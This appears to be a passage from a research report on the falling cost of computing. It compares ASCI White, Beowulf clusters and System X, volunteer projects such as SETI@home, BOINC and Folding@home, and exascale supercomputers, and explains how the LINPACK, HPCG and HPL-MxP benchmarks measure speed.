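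On LINPACK, however, the Earth Simulator cost $16,700 per gigaFLOP/s. Livermore had spent $15 million enlarging a building for ASCI White and improving its power and cooling. With this included, White cost $17,300 per gigaFLOP/s, slightly more than the Earth Simulator.

### What an operation cost

White entered classified service after its dedication on 15 August 2001, and Livermore retired it 1,807 days later, on 27 July 2006. If it was available 90 percent of the time, it ran for 1.4 × 10^8 seconds. At a constant six megawatts over the whole period, it would have used 260 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $16 million at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding the $110 million price and $15 million for building work brings the total to $141 million.

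The first three rows of this table use Epoch AI's range for common supercomputer work, 5 to 20 percent of peak. The last row assumes that White ran at its LINPACK speed throughout.

| Average speed | Operations over its service life | Cost per operation | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of peak | 8.6 × 10^19 | $1.6 × 10^-12 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 10% of peak | 1.7 × 10^20 | $8 × 10^-13 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
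| 20% of peak | 3.5 × 10^20 | $4 × 10^-13 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| LINPACK speed (59%) | 1.0 × 10^21 | $1.4 × 10^-13 | 7 × 10^12 |

Electricity makes up about a ninth of the total, so a different power price would have little effect on these figures. The total leaves out staff, software and any maintenance after the first two years. According to S&TR, ASCI spent two dollars on software for every dollar on hardware. If that ratio held for White, software would add $220 million and more than double the cost per operation.

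The cost of a single job is easier to estimate, because it depends on how much of the machine the job used and for how long, not on the program's speed. For ASCI's 2001 milestone, a Livermore team used 1,024 of White's processors for 39 days to simulate the explosion of a complete weapon. Using an eighth of the machine for that long accounts for about $420,000 of the $141 million.

By later standards, White did little computation for its price. Even at its LINPACK speed, it would have taken almost its entire service life to perform 10^21 FLOP, the same amount as the training run that cost $500,000 on the hypothetical machine in the first section.

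### Beowulf clusters and System X

A Beowulf cluster is a group of ordinary personal computers that work together on one problem, using a standard network and free software such as Linux. According to PCQuest's *Supercomputers*, traditional supercomputers cost about $10,000 per gigaFLOP/s in 2000, Beowulfs cost around $3,000, and the price of the cheapest new clusters had fallen below $1,000. The article does not specify whether these prices are for peak or measured speed, but its figure for traditional machines is close to White's price at peak.

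A week after ASCI White's launch, a member of the Beowulf mailing list for cluster builders asked whether anyone had beaten its price of $8,900 per gigaFLOP/s. Lindahl (2000), in *IBM ASCI White*, replied that it was hard to build a cluster that cost so much, even at list prices, and noted that White's 1.5 gigaFLOP/s per processor was a theoretical peak.

PCQuest describes two of the new clusters. KLAT2, at the University of Kentucky, had 64 working nodes, each with one 700-megahertz AMD processor, and reached 64 gigaFLOP/s. That speed was measured on 32-bit numbers, while LINPACK uses 64-bit ones, so KLAT2's price per gigaFLOP/s is not directly comparable with White's. Bunyip, at the Australian National University, had 96 two-processor machines and reached 163 gigaFLOP/s out of a peak of 193. Its price-performance won it a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

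Virginia Tech applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2003 it assembled System X from 1,100 Apple Power Mac G5 computers, each with two 2-gigahertz processors. Each processor could finish four floating-point operations per cycle, which gave the whole machine a peak of 17.6 teraFLOP/s. System X scored just over 10 teraFLOP/s on LINPACK and ranked third in the world. It cost $5.2 million, or about $300 per gigaFLOP/s at peak and $500 per gigaFLOP/s on LINPACK, a thirtieth of White's price per gigaFLOP/s.

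System X scored 12.25 teraFLOP/s after Virginia Tech rebuilt it in 2004 with Apple's Xserve servers, for about another $600,000. Some accounts cite this later score instead of the original one. Dividing the original $5.2 million by the later score gives $424 per gigaFLOP/s, which is not the price of either version.

### What the extra money bought

White had about 6,000 gigabytes of memory, while the early clusters KLAT2 and Bunyip had 8 and 37. Relative to peak speed, White had about two and a half times as much memory as Bunyip. The 1999 simulation of a weapon's primary needed about 300 gigabytes, so neither cluster could have held it in memory, even with unlimited running time.

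The processors also had to exchange data while they worked. A simulation divides an object into millions of small zones, and each zone affects its neighbours, so a processor often has to wait for another's results. White's switch moved 800 megabytes per second from each node, or 50 for each processor. KLAT2's builders nominally matched the per-processor figure by fitting four cheap network cards to every one-processor node, but they had to connect only 64 nodes, while IBM had to supply data to 8,192 processors. Fast links add little on a job that splits into independent pieces, such as the one run by SETI@home, a volunteer project that compared itself with White.

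By the time of System X, the difference in link speed was smaller. System X achieved about the same share of its peak on LINPACK as White had, so its network was evidently fast enough for that benchmark.

Reliability matters most on long jobs, because a failure can waste days of work. ASCI Red's designers had predicted a hardware failure every 27 hours, but it ran for several hundred hours on average between failures, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. White was much less reliable at first. Its nodes failed at random, which made long calculations impossible. After weeks of investigation, IBM traced the fault to small connectors inside the nodes and sent engineers to take every node apart and replace the connectors. Livermore had refused to accept the machine until it worked, so IBM bore the risk. A university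 that builds its own cluster usually has to find and fix such a fault itself.

System X also had a reliability problem because its Power Macs lacked error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs bits flipped by cosmic rays or other interference. In a machine with so many memory chips, such errors can spoil a long calculation. The rebuilt version used Xserves, which had this memory, so its total price of $5.8 million is a fairer comparison with White's.

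Clusters were a good substitute for supercomputers on smaller jobs, as Livermore's own purchases show. Most of its weapons work was still two-dimensional and did not need a whole supercomputer, and running many small jobs on a supercomputer delayed the large ones. In 2002 the laboratory bought MCR, a Linux cluster of 1,152 two-processor nodes with a fast specialised network, for unclassified research. By June 2003, MCR was third on the TOP500 list, ahead of White. ASCI later began buying clusters for smaller weapons jobs too, while keeping its largest machines for calculations that needed them.

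A price can also look low because it leaves out part of the hardware. Science News compared White with the TeraGrid, a $53 million project to deliver more than 11.6 teraFLOP/s by April 2003. That is about $4,600 per gigaFLOP/s, half White's price at peak performance. But the project joined existing supercomputers at four sites, and the $53 million did not include the cost of those machines.

### The change in price

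Comparing White with System X greatly overstates how fast computing became cheaper. The price of LINPACK performance fell thirtyfold between the two machines, which would mean that computing per dollar doubled every seven months. Among clusters, the price fell more slowly, from about $3,000 per gigaFLOP/s for a typical Beowulf in 2000 to $500 for System X in 2003. That is a sixfold improvement, or a doubling every 14 months, which almost matches Nordhaus's growth rate for 1995 to 2006. Measured from the cheapest clusters of 2000, at just under $1,000 per gigaFLOP/s, the improvement is only about twofold.

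The prices in the table are not adjusted for inflation. White's price includes two years of maintenance, and the Earth Simulator's includes the building that housed it.

| Machine | Year | Price | Peak (gigaFLOP/s) | LINPACK (gigaFLOP/s) | Dollars per gigaFLOP/s, peak | Dollars per gigaFLOP/s, LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White, first score | 2000 | $110 million | 12,288 | 4,938 | $8,950 | $22,300 |
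| ASCI White, later score | 2001 | $110 million | 12,288 | 7,226 | $8,950 | $15,200 |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | about $600 million | 40,960 | 35,860 | $14,600 | $16,700 |
| System X, original | 2003 | $5.2 million | 17,600 | just over 10,000 | $300 | about $500 |
| System X, rebuilt | 2004 | $5.8 million | 20,240 | 12,250 | $290 | $470 |

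## SETI@home, Folding@home and donated computing

Volunteer computing splits a large calculation among computers whose owners donate processing time. SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, searched radio recordings for signals from other civilisations this way from 1999 to 2020. Brown reported in *SETI@home*, an article from about 2001, that the project ran at about 15 teraFLOP/s and had so far cost $500,000, while the supercomputer ASCI White ran at 12 teraFLOP/s and cost $110 million. That is $33 per gigaFLOP/s for SETI@home and about $9,000 for ASCI White.

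White's price includes the computers, but SETI@home's excludes them because the volunteers had already bought them. The volunteers also paid for the electricity. With both included, an operation on SETI@home cost roughly as much as one on White.

### How the system worked

SETI@home's recordings came mainly from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. In the early years the observatory's internet connection was too slow to carry them, so tapes went to Berkeley by post. A program there divided the recorded band into 256 narrow frequency ranges and cut each range into 107-second segments, each of which made up one work unit. Consecutive segments overlapped by 20 seconds so that a signal lasting about 13 seconds, the time a point in the sky typically took to cross the telescope's view, would fall entirely within at least one segment.

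A volunteer's computer downloaded a work unit of about 350 kilobytes, analysed it when the owner was not using the computer, and sent back about one kilobyte listing anything unusual. Around 2001, the analysis took about ten hours on a PC with a 500-megahertz processor. The work units were independent, so no computer had to wait for another.

The analysis took so long because the signal's frequency might drift at an unknown rate. A transmitter on a rotating planet speeds up or slows down relative to the Earth, which changes the frequency received here. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that corrected the data for up to 123,000 different drift rates and searched the results at up to 15 levels of frequency detail. The program used about half its arithmetic to separate the signal into its frequencies and most of the rest to look for regular pulses.

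Some results were wrong because processors overheated, programs had bugs, or a few volunteers faked results to climb the project's public rankings. SETI@home therefore sent each work unit to more than one computer and compared the answers. Different processors round numbers differently, so the project accepted two results if their frequencies matched to within 0.1 hertz and quantities such as signal power matched to within 1 percent. If the results differed by more than this, a third computer repeated the work.

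Sending every work unit to two computers halved the useful computing power. The project later checked computers only at random once they had returned several correct results in a row. According to Korpela and colleagues, this cut the loss to a few percent. A company can usually trust its own computers without running every calculation twice, so early volunteer speeds need to be halved before comparing them with a supercomputer's.

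### What the 15 teraFLOP/s measured

SETI@home's speed was based on work done, whereas White's 12 teraFLOP/s was a peak rating. In the year from July 2001, volunteers returned 221 million results, each taking about 3.9 × 10^12 operations. The total of 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP works out to 27 teraFLOP/s, the average speed the project reported for the period.

In this respect, the comparison with ASCI White understated SETI@home's relative speed. ASCI White reached only 7.2 teraFLOP/s on LINPACK, according to TOP500, and probably 0.6 to 2.5 teraFLOP/s on ordinary scientific programs.

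Many of the 221 million results repeated work that another computer had done. A receiver recording continuously would fill only about 92 million work units a year, so unless the project was working through a large backlog, more than half of the results were duplicates. If the same share of results were duplicates when SETI@home ran at 15 teraFLOP/s, it was doing about 6 teraFLOP/s of distinct work.

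An inefficient program can also inflate an operation count. Home computers of the time had very little fast memory, and fetching a number from main memory could take as long as dozens of additions. The project's programmers therefore chose a pulse-search method that needed more additions but fewer fetches. It finished sooner on those machines but raised the number of operations in each work unit. The project also sometimes had more computers than data to give them, so it searched each unit more thoroughly. That improved the science, but the extra operations were presumably less useful than the first ones.

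Leaving out the hardware makes a much larger difference. By the figures above, a 500-megahertz PC ran the analysis at about 0.11 gigaFLOP/s, so 15 teraFLOP/s required the equivalent of 140,000 such PCs running continuously. At an assumed $1,000 each, they would have cost $140 million, more than White did.

### Gray's accounts

In *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, gave a fuller account of who paid. Using prices from early 2003, he estimated that a dollar paid for either eight hours on a 2-gigahertz PC or sending one gigabyte over the internet. He warned that his figures were accurate only to within a factor of three.

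By then SETI@home had used 1.3 million years of processor time, which Gray valued at more than $1 billion ($1.4 billion at eight hours per dollar). The computers had also used 10^12 watt-hours of electricity, worth about $100 million. The project had sent out a billion jobs of half a megabyte each, which Gray estimated had cost about $1 million to send. Volunteers contributed more than a thousand dollars' worth of computing and electricity for every dollar spent on sending them data.

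SETI@home had performed 1.87 × 10^21 operations by August 2002. At the speeds it reported around that time, the total would have reached about 2.5 × 10^21 by early 2003. Dividing Gray's costs by this total gives the price of an operation:

| Costs included | Total | Cost per operation | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | $1 million | $4 × 10^-16 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Network traffic and electricity | $101 million | $4 × 10^-14 | 2.5 × 10^13 |
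| Network traffic, electricity and processor time | $1.1 billion | $4.4 × 10^-13 | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| The same work on new 2-gigahertz PCs | about $215 million | $9 × 10^-14 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| ASCI White, at 20 percent of peak | $141 million | $4 × 10^-13 | 2.5 × 10^12 |

With all costs included, SETI@home cost about the same per operation as White running at 20 percent of its peak. But Gray overvalued the donated time by pricing every hour as an hour on a new 2-gigahertz PC, when most volunteers had slower machines. He reported that SETI@home received 1,300 years of processor time in one day in February 2003, equivalent to 475,000 processors running all day. At the project's speed of 54 teraFLOP/s, each processor averaged only 0.11 gigaFLOP/s, the same as the old 500-megahertz PC.

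The fourth row corrects for this by assuming that a 2-gigahertz PC would have done the analysis four times as fast as a 500-megahertz one. On that assumption, someone who bought new PCs for the job would have paid about a fifth as much per operation as White's owners did. Cheap clusters had a similar advantage on jobs that didn't need White's network or memory.

Which row to use depends on the purpose. Most volunteers would have owned a computer anyway, so the additional cost of SETI@home to society was mainly electricity, and even that cost is uncertain. Gray's figure implies about 90 watts per computer, which is reasonable if owners left their machines on for the project but too high if the machines would have been running anyway. *BOINC* (2019), a paper on the software that SETI@home later adopted, adds that in cool climates the waste heat helps to warm the house, so the net energy cost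 may be zero. However, Korpela and colleagues report that some volunteers bought powerful computers specially to run SETI@home, and the total should include the price of those computers.

A forecaster estimating the cost of a large calculation should use the rows that include the hardware, because a donated computer is free only while its owner has no other use for it and nobody else is asking for it.

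The project's own spending also understates the resources it used, because companies including Sun, Intel and Nvidia donated equipment. Its servers grew from three desktop computers to about 20 dedicated machines.

### Which calculations can be sent out

Gray also worked out when it pays to send a calculation to a distant computer. At his prices, a dollar bought either 10^13 processor instructions or 10^9 bytes of network traffic, so the two costs are equal at

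10^13 / 10^9 = 10,000 instructions per byte.

A job that does less computing than this per byte sent or received costs more to transmit than to run. Gray thought that sending a job away became really attractive only at about 30,000 instructions per byte, and he raised the figure to 100,000 in his conclusions.

SETI@home passed the test easily. It performed 3.9 × 10^12 operations on 350 kilobytes, or about 11 million per byte, roughly a thousand times the break-even point. Gray wrote that the project's ratio of computing cost to network cost was 10,000 to 1, but his own dollar figures, $1 billion and $1 million, give 1,000 to 1. His unit prices without rounding give nearly 3,000 to 1, because a billion jobs of half a megabyte total only half a million gigabytes. His stated ratio is too high by a factor of three to ten, though SETI@home would be an excellent candidate at any of these ratios.

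Most everyday computing fails the test. Network traffic made up 99 percent of the cost of downloading a large file from a server and 88 percent of the cost of serving a web page. Gray's scientific and commercial examples cover a wider range:

| Job | Instructions per byte | Suitable for distant computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading data into a database | about 1,000 | No |
| Finding stars and galaxies in survey images | about 10,000 | Breaks even |
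| Rendering images for the film *Toy Story 2* | 200,000 to 600,000 | Yes |
| Simulating a crack spreading through an object | more than 1 million | No |
| SETI@home | about 11 million | Yes |

The crack simulation was unsuitable for donated computing, despite its high ratio of computation to data, because its processors had to keep exchanging data while they ran. It took in 100 megabytes, produced 10 gigabytes and needed more than seven years of processor time, so sending its input and output over the internet would have cost little. The break-even rule counts only that input and output, and leaves out the data exchanged during the run. Gray recommended a Beowulf cluster for such jobs, because moving a byte between machines in the same room cost about a ten-thousandth as much as moving it over the internet. The nuclear weapons simulations that ran on White also need constant exchange between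 processors, as does training an AI model on scattered machines.

The 10,000 figure reflects 2003 prices. Gray noted that over the previous 40 years the price of telecommunications had fallen much more slowly than that of other information technology. As long as this continued, the threshold would keep rising, because the number of instructions a dollar bought would grow faster than the number of bytes it could send. If network prices fell faster than computing prices, the threshold would drop and more kinds of work would qualify. *Astropulse* (2012), which describes a sister project that searched the same recordings for very short pulses, gives a general rule that holds under either trend: a calculation suits volunteer computing only if the computing would cost more than distributing the data.

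### From 54 to 600 teraFLOP/s

SETI@home averaged 54 teraFLOP/s on 26 January 2003. This was less than the combined peak speed of the world's four fastest supercomputers, although Gray wrote that it was more. The first and fourth machines on the TOP500 list at the time, the Earth Simulator and ASCI White, had a combined peak of 53 teraFLOP/s even without the second and third. A later comparison in CERN Courier is sounder. It puts SETI@home at more than 60 teraFLOP/s from about a million PCs, well above the Earth Simulator's LINPACK score of 36.

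According to Korpela and colleagues, SETI@home was running at about 100 teraFLOP/s by 2006. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, a study of the computers in a typical volunteer project, found almost the same sustained speed, 95.5 teraFLOP/s. SETI@home ran at about 600 teraFLOP/s in 2020, its final year of computing.

The number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000 over the same 14 years. The average computer's contribution therefore rose from 0.29 to 4.3 gigaFLOP/s, a fifteenfold increase, or about 21 percent a year. This is slower than many estimates of the growth in computing per dollar, but it isn't a price trend, because it depends on what computers people owned, how long they kept them and how many hours they left them running.

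Much of the increase came from graphics processors (GPUs), which SETI@home could use from about 2010. On Windows computers, GPUs eventually did 86 percent of the work. A typical job took a little over two hours on an ordinary processor and about nine minutes with the most widely used GPU version of the program. Volunteers wrote some of the faster versions, so part of the gain came from better software on hardware people already had.

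Korpela and colleagues also report that SETI@home used roughly 6 × 10^23 operations in total. The speeds in the same paper don't support this figure. If the speed rose steadily from 100 to 600 teraFLOP/s, it averaged 350 over the 14 years, or 4.4 × 10^8 seconds:

3.5 × 10^14 × 4.4 × 10^8 = 1.5 × 10^23 operations.

The years before 2006 add at most another 0.2 × 10^23 FLOP, even if the project ran at 100 teraFLOP/s from the day it opened. This brings the sum to less than a third of the published total. Running at 600 teraFLOP/s for all 14 years would give less than half of the published total.

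The speed may have been higher at some point between 2006 and 2020. *BOINC* and the abstract of the 2025 paper both put SETI@home's speed at about 1 petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s). But a steady petaFLOP/s from 2006 to 2020 would produce only 4.4 × 10^23 operations. Reaching 6 × 10^23 at that speed takes 19 years, almost the whole life of the project, and for the first several years SETI@home ran at less than a tenth of that speed. The 6 × 10^23 figure may come from multiplying the rounded speed by the project's length.

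A total of about 2 × 10^23 operations fits the reported speeds much better. Three of the hypothetical $30 million machines from the first section would perform about as many operations in five years. The total includes every repeated work unit, so the amount of distinct computing was smaller.

### BOINC

SETI@home's original program did only one job, and volunteers had to install a new version whenever the scientists changed the analysis. In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, free software that any research group can use to distribute work. A volunteer installs BOINC once and chooses which projects to support, and it updates the scientific programs automatically. Groups have used it to study the climate, search for drugs and look for gravitational waves.

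Estimates of BOINC's combined speed differ by more than a factor of three. *BOINC* puts it at 93 petaFLOP/s, from about 4 million processor cores and 560,000 GPUs. *Powershare Mechanics* (2019) gives 27 petaFLOP/s for 2 December 2018, only a few months before the other paper appeared, which is too short a time for growth to explain the gap. The higher figure is also hard to reconcile with the speeds of individual projects, because *BOINC* gives only about 1 petaFLOP/s each for three well-known ones, SETI@home, Einstein@Home and Rosetta@home. Either other projects supplied nearly all of the 93 petaFLOP/s, or the two papers measure speed differently. Forecasts that rely on BOINC's capacity should use the lower figure until someone explains the difference.

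Some BOINC users are rewarded for their computing with Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency, so they are not donating it in the ordinary sense. According to *Powershare Mechanics*, Gridcoin's team of 3,019 active users supplied more than a quarter of BOINC's total computing power in December 2018. That is over 2 teraFLOP/s per user, hundreds of times the power of the average SETI@home computer. Users who contribute this much probably run several GPUs, and the reward presumably covers part of the electricity bill for some of them.

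The BOINC paper makes a cost comparison similar to the one with ASCI White. It estimates that 1 petaFLOP/s on Amazon's cloud service would require 20,000 rented machines and cost $42 million a year, 420 times as much as volunteer computing. This implies that volunteer computing costs about $100,000 a year. That amount might cover a small research group's servers and staff, but the volunteers pay for the computers, electricity and internet connections.

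Counting the volunteers' electricity removes most of volunteer computing's cost advantage over the cloud. In 2020, SETI@home had 140,000 computers and ran at 0.6 petaFLOP/s, so 1 petaFLOP/s would have needed about 230,000 computers. If each drew an extra 50 watts around the clock, the electricity would cost about $10 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cloud would then cost four times as much as volunteer computing instead of 420 times.

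The cloud price may be too high. Each rented machine in the comparison supplies 50 gigaFLOP/s, which suggests ordinary processors, whereas GPUs did most of SETI@home's work. Renting GPUs might have narrowed the gap further. For a scientist with a small grant, though, the relevant price is still $100,000. Volunteers willingly cover most of the cost, so research that nobody would have paid for can go ahead.

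### Folding@home and the exaFLOP/s

Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold and move. A single long simulation would be hard to divide among them, because each step depends on the one before. Its scientists run many short simulations from different starting points and combine the results statistically, so most of the computers can work independently.

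Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Folding@home began simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus, and a great many volunteers joined. It announced in March 2020 that it had passed one exaFLOP/s, and in April that it had reached 2.4 exaFLOP/s. No supercomputer had yet reached one exaFLOP/s on the LINPACK benchmark.

The announced speeds depend on how the project counts operations. Its statistics give two figures for the same work. The "native" figure counts the operations the hardware performs. The "x86" figure, named after the family of processors in most PCs, counts the operations such a processor would have needed. For GPUs, the x86 figure is roughly twice the native one, because a GPU has special circuits that can calculate a function such as an exponential in one operation, while an ordinary PC processor needs a series of multiplications and additions.

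The 2.4 exaFLOP/s was an x86 figure, so the native speed was probably not much more than one exaFLOP/s. The x86 figure is useful for estimating how many ordinary PCs the volunteers replaced, but the native figure is better for a series of hardware speeds because the x86 figure counts operations the GPUs never performed. Neither is equivalent to a LINPACK score, because Folding@home does most of its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers and its computers don't have to cooperate on one tightly connected problem.

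Folding@home's scientists later made a more cautious estimate of the peak, 1.01 exaFLOP/s, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. BOINC had twice as many GPUs and almost as many cores, but even the higher estimate of its speed is only a tenth of that. Newer GPUs could explain some of the difference, but the way the speeds were calculated probably explains more. Folding@home's scientists multiplied the number of machines by an assumed speed for each, while BOINC's figure is an average throughput.

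Most of the extra volunteers left, and within a few years Folding@home's reported speed had fallen to less than a tenth of its April 2020 peak. SETI@home had earlier peaked at about a million active participants, during the first year of heavy press coverage, and the number fell gradually once the coverage stopped. According to *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer* (Anderson, 2006), nearly six million people had taken part by July 2006, but only about 350,000 computers were still active that year. The project's team rankings, message boards and lists of top contributors helped keep some volunteers.

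This turnover makes a volunteer project's peak speed a poor basis for estimating how much computing it will deliver. At 2.4 exaFLOP/s, Folding@home would have matched SETI@home's likely lifetime total of 2 × 10^23 operations in about a day. But to estimate a year's output, a forecaster would need to know how many volunteers would remain in the following months, which depended largely on the news.

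## Exascale supercomputers and the limits of peak ratings, 2004 to 2026

An exascale supercomputer performs at least 10^18 operations per second, or one exaFLOP/s, on the LINPACK benchmark. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first to reach that speed. By November 2026, the TOP500 list included five such machines. China's LineShine leads the list with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 300,000 times ASCI White's score.

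LineShine also has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s. It scored 7.92 exaFLOP/s on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic and 0.022 exaFLOP/s on one that depends on memory. The highest of these figures is 360 times the lowest, so a price per gigaFLOP/s means little unless the kind of speed is stated.

### What a gigaFLOP/s cost after 2004

This table continues the price series from ASCI White and System X with five machines that the US Department of Energy bought. It lists the year each machine entered the TOP500, its best LINPACK score, and its price in dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

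| Machine | Year | Price | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | LINPACK (petaFLOP/s) | Dollars per gigaFLOP/s, peak | Dollars per gigaFLOP/s, LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 2008 | $100–133 million | 1.46 | 1.1 | $69–91 | $90–120 |
| Sequoia | 2012 | about $250 million | 20.1 | 17.2 | $12.40 | $14.60 |
| Summit | 2018 | about $200 million | 201 | 149 | $1.00 | $1.35 |
| Frontier | 2022 | about $600 million | 2,056 | 1,353 | $0.29 | $0.44 |
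| El Capitan | 2024 | about $600 million | 2,821 | 1,809 | $0.21 | $0.33 |

The prices of these supercomputers are less certain than their speeds. In 2019 the US Department of Energy announced contracts of about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, and Frontier's contract included money for developing the technology. In 2014 the department had announced $325 million for Summit and a sister machine, Sierra, and press reports usually put Summit's share at $200 million. IBM did not disclose what Sequoia cost, so $250 million is an outside estimate. Reports differ on Roadrunner's price.

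White, Sequoia and El Capitan make the most consistent comparison, because Livermore used all three for nuclear weapons work. The price of LINPACK performance fell about a thousandfold between White in 2001 and Sequoia in 2012, or tenfold every 3.6 years. It then fell only 44-fold by El Capitan's arrival in late 2024, or tenfold every 7.6 years. Adjusting for inflation shortens the second figure to about seven years. If the estimate of Sequoia's price is wrong by up to 50 percent in either direction, the unadjusted figure could be between 6.8 and 9.2 years, which is still a much slower decline than before 2012.

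The choice of starting machine has a larger effect. White was expensive for its time, which makes the early fall look steep. If the series starts instead with the rebuilt System X, at $470 per gigaFLOP/s in 2004, prices fell tenfold about every five years until 2012. Prices also fell unevenly after 2012, dropping nearly elevenfold in the six years between Sequoia and Summit but only fourfold in the six years between Summit and El Capitan.

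The cost per operation has fallen too. Suppose El Capitan runs for five years at 90 percent availability, drawing the 29.7 megawatts it uses on LINPACK. At the 6 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed for White, electricity adds $78 million, bringing the total cost to $678 million, excluding building work, staff and software. At LINPACK speed, a dollar buys about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP. White performed about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per dollar at LINPACK speed, also excluding building work, so a dollar buys about 47,000 times as much computing on El Capitan.

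LineShine can't be added to the price series because its owners do not appear to have published what it cost. In 2018 the same centre in Shenzhen planned to spend about 3 billion yuan ($470.6 million) on an exascale machine, according to OpenGov Asia, and expected to have it by 2020. Dividing that budget by LineShine's LINPACK score gives 21 cents per gigaFLOP/s. But engineers began developing LineShine's hardware only in 2023, so the old budget is weak evidence of what LineShine cost.

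### Slower growth on the TOP500

Growth in the combined speed of the TOP500 machines slowed by a similar amount. Their total LINPACK score rose from about 1.1 teraFLOP/s in June 1993 to 223 petaFLOP/s in June 2013, or 84 percent a year (tenfold every 3.8 years). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports a total of 19.57 exaFLOP/s in November 2026, so growth since 2013 has averaged about 40 percent a year (tenfold every 6.9 years).

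The total depends on purchases as well as technology, so it grows more slowly if laboratories keep their old machines for longer, even when new machines improve as fast as before. Replacement and growth both seem to have slowed. The Next Platform (2015) reported that growth had been at an all-time low for two years and that owners were replacing machines far less often than usual. Several national laboratories were waiting for large systems due between late 2016 and 2018.

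The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the first signs of the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors used proportionately less power. The article also suggests that some buyers were saving their budgets for exascale machines.

TOP500 (2020) also described a flattening growth curve when the list's total performance rose from 2.22 to just 2.43 exaFLOP/s in six months, with fewer new machines than on any earlier list. TOP500 (2026) reported that the total grew by 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026, with a record low of 27 new machines and no changes among the top ten.

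The compilers blame the latest slowdown on demand from AI companies rather than a lack of technical progress. They say memory and other components have become harder to obtain because the largest cloud companies are buying so many (ITPro, *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, 2026). Those companies put the hardware in private AI data centres, most of which never appear on the list. This explanation is plausible for 2026, but it can't account for a slowdown already visible in 2013, when AI companies bought little hardware. The end of Dennard scaling and slower replacement fit the earlier period better.

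### What LINPACK computes

LINPACK solves n equations in n unknowns, where almost every equation involves every unknown. The program uses the first equation to eliminate the first unknown from all the others, then uses the second equation to eliminate the second unknown from those that remain, and so on. When k equations remain, removing an unknown takes about k multiplications and k subtractions in each, or 2k^2 operations altogether. Adding up all the steps gives

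2 × (1^2 + 2^2 + ... + (n − 1)^2) ≈ (2/3) n^3 operations.

Once only one unknown is left, the program works backwards to find the others, which takes comparatively little work. The score is the number of operations divided by the running time.

TOP500 lists LineShine's run at n = 37,647,359. The formula gives 3.56 × 10^22 operations, which take four and a half hours at 2.198 exaFLOP/s. The coefficients form a grid of 1.42 × 10^15 numbers, which at eight bytes each fill 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory.

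Supercomputers come closer to their peak ratings on LINPACK than on many scientific programs, which use each number only a few times after fetching it. LINPACK solves a system of n linear equations, and the arithmetic grows with the cube of n while the data grows only with the square. In LineShine's run, each number took part in about 25 million operations on average. A processor can load a block of numbers into its fast internal memory and use them many times before it needs the next block, so its arithmetic units rarely wait for data. Operators make n as large as memory allows because the ratio of arithmetic to data rises with n.

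### HPCG and HPL-MxP

The High Performance Conjugate Gradients benchmark (HPCG) also solves equations, but ones like those in a physical simulation. Each unknown represents a point in a three-dimensional grid, and each equation links one point to at most 26 neighbours. Nearly all the coefficients are therefore zero, and the program stores only the others. It starts with a guess at the solution and improves it in repeated passes. In each pass, it fetches the coefficients from memory and uses each one for only one multiplication and one addition.

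Memory speed therefore sets the limit. Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes can fetch about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory, or 1.8 × 10^17 bytes per second for the whole machine. A coefficient and the label for its position take about 12 bytes and supply two operations. The machine can thus perform at most

1.8 × 10^17 / 12 × 2 = 3 × 10^16 operations per second,

or 30 petaFLOP/s, about 1 percent of its peak. Its actual score was 22. Faster arithmetic units would hardly have improved the result.

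HPL-MxP, by contrast, rewards fast, imprecise arithmetic. It solves a dense system like LINPACK's, but the program may carry out the elimination with 16-bit numbers. It then measures the error in the approximate answer using 64-bit arithmetic and corrects it repeatedly until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. Each correction takes a number of operations proportional to n^2, so nearly all the work is in the elimination. The score still uses the operation count of the full elimination, although most of those operations are less precise than LINPACK's.

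TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the three benchmark scores for the leading machines, here in exaFLOP/s beside their 64-bit peaks:

| Machine | Peak | LINPACK | HPL-MxP | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.736 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 0.0220 |
| El Capitan | 2.821 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 0.0174 |
| Frontier | 2.056 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 0.0141 |

LineShine also beats El Capitan on HPCG, but El Capitan is twice as fast on HPL-MxP. LineShine has no GPUs, and its processors run 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic. The American machines' GPUs contain circuits that gain much more from lower precision. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, scored 24.4 times as high on HPL-MxP as on LINPACK.

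Sources can differ even on a machine's peak. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives El Capitan's peak as 2.74 exaFLOP/s, while Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* cites Livermore's figure of 2.821 exaFLOP/s. This 3 percent difference is much smaller than the differences between benchmarks.

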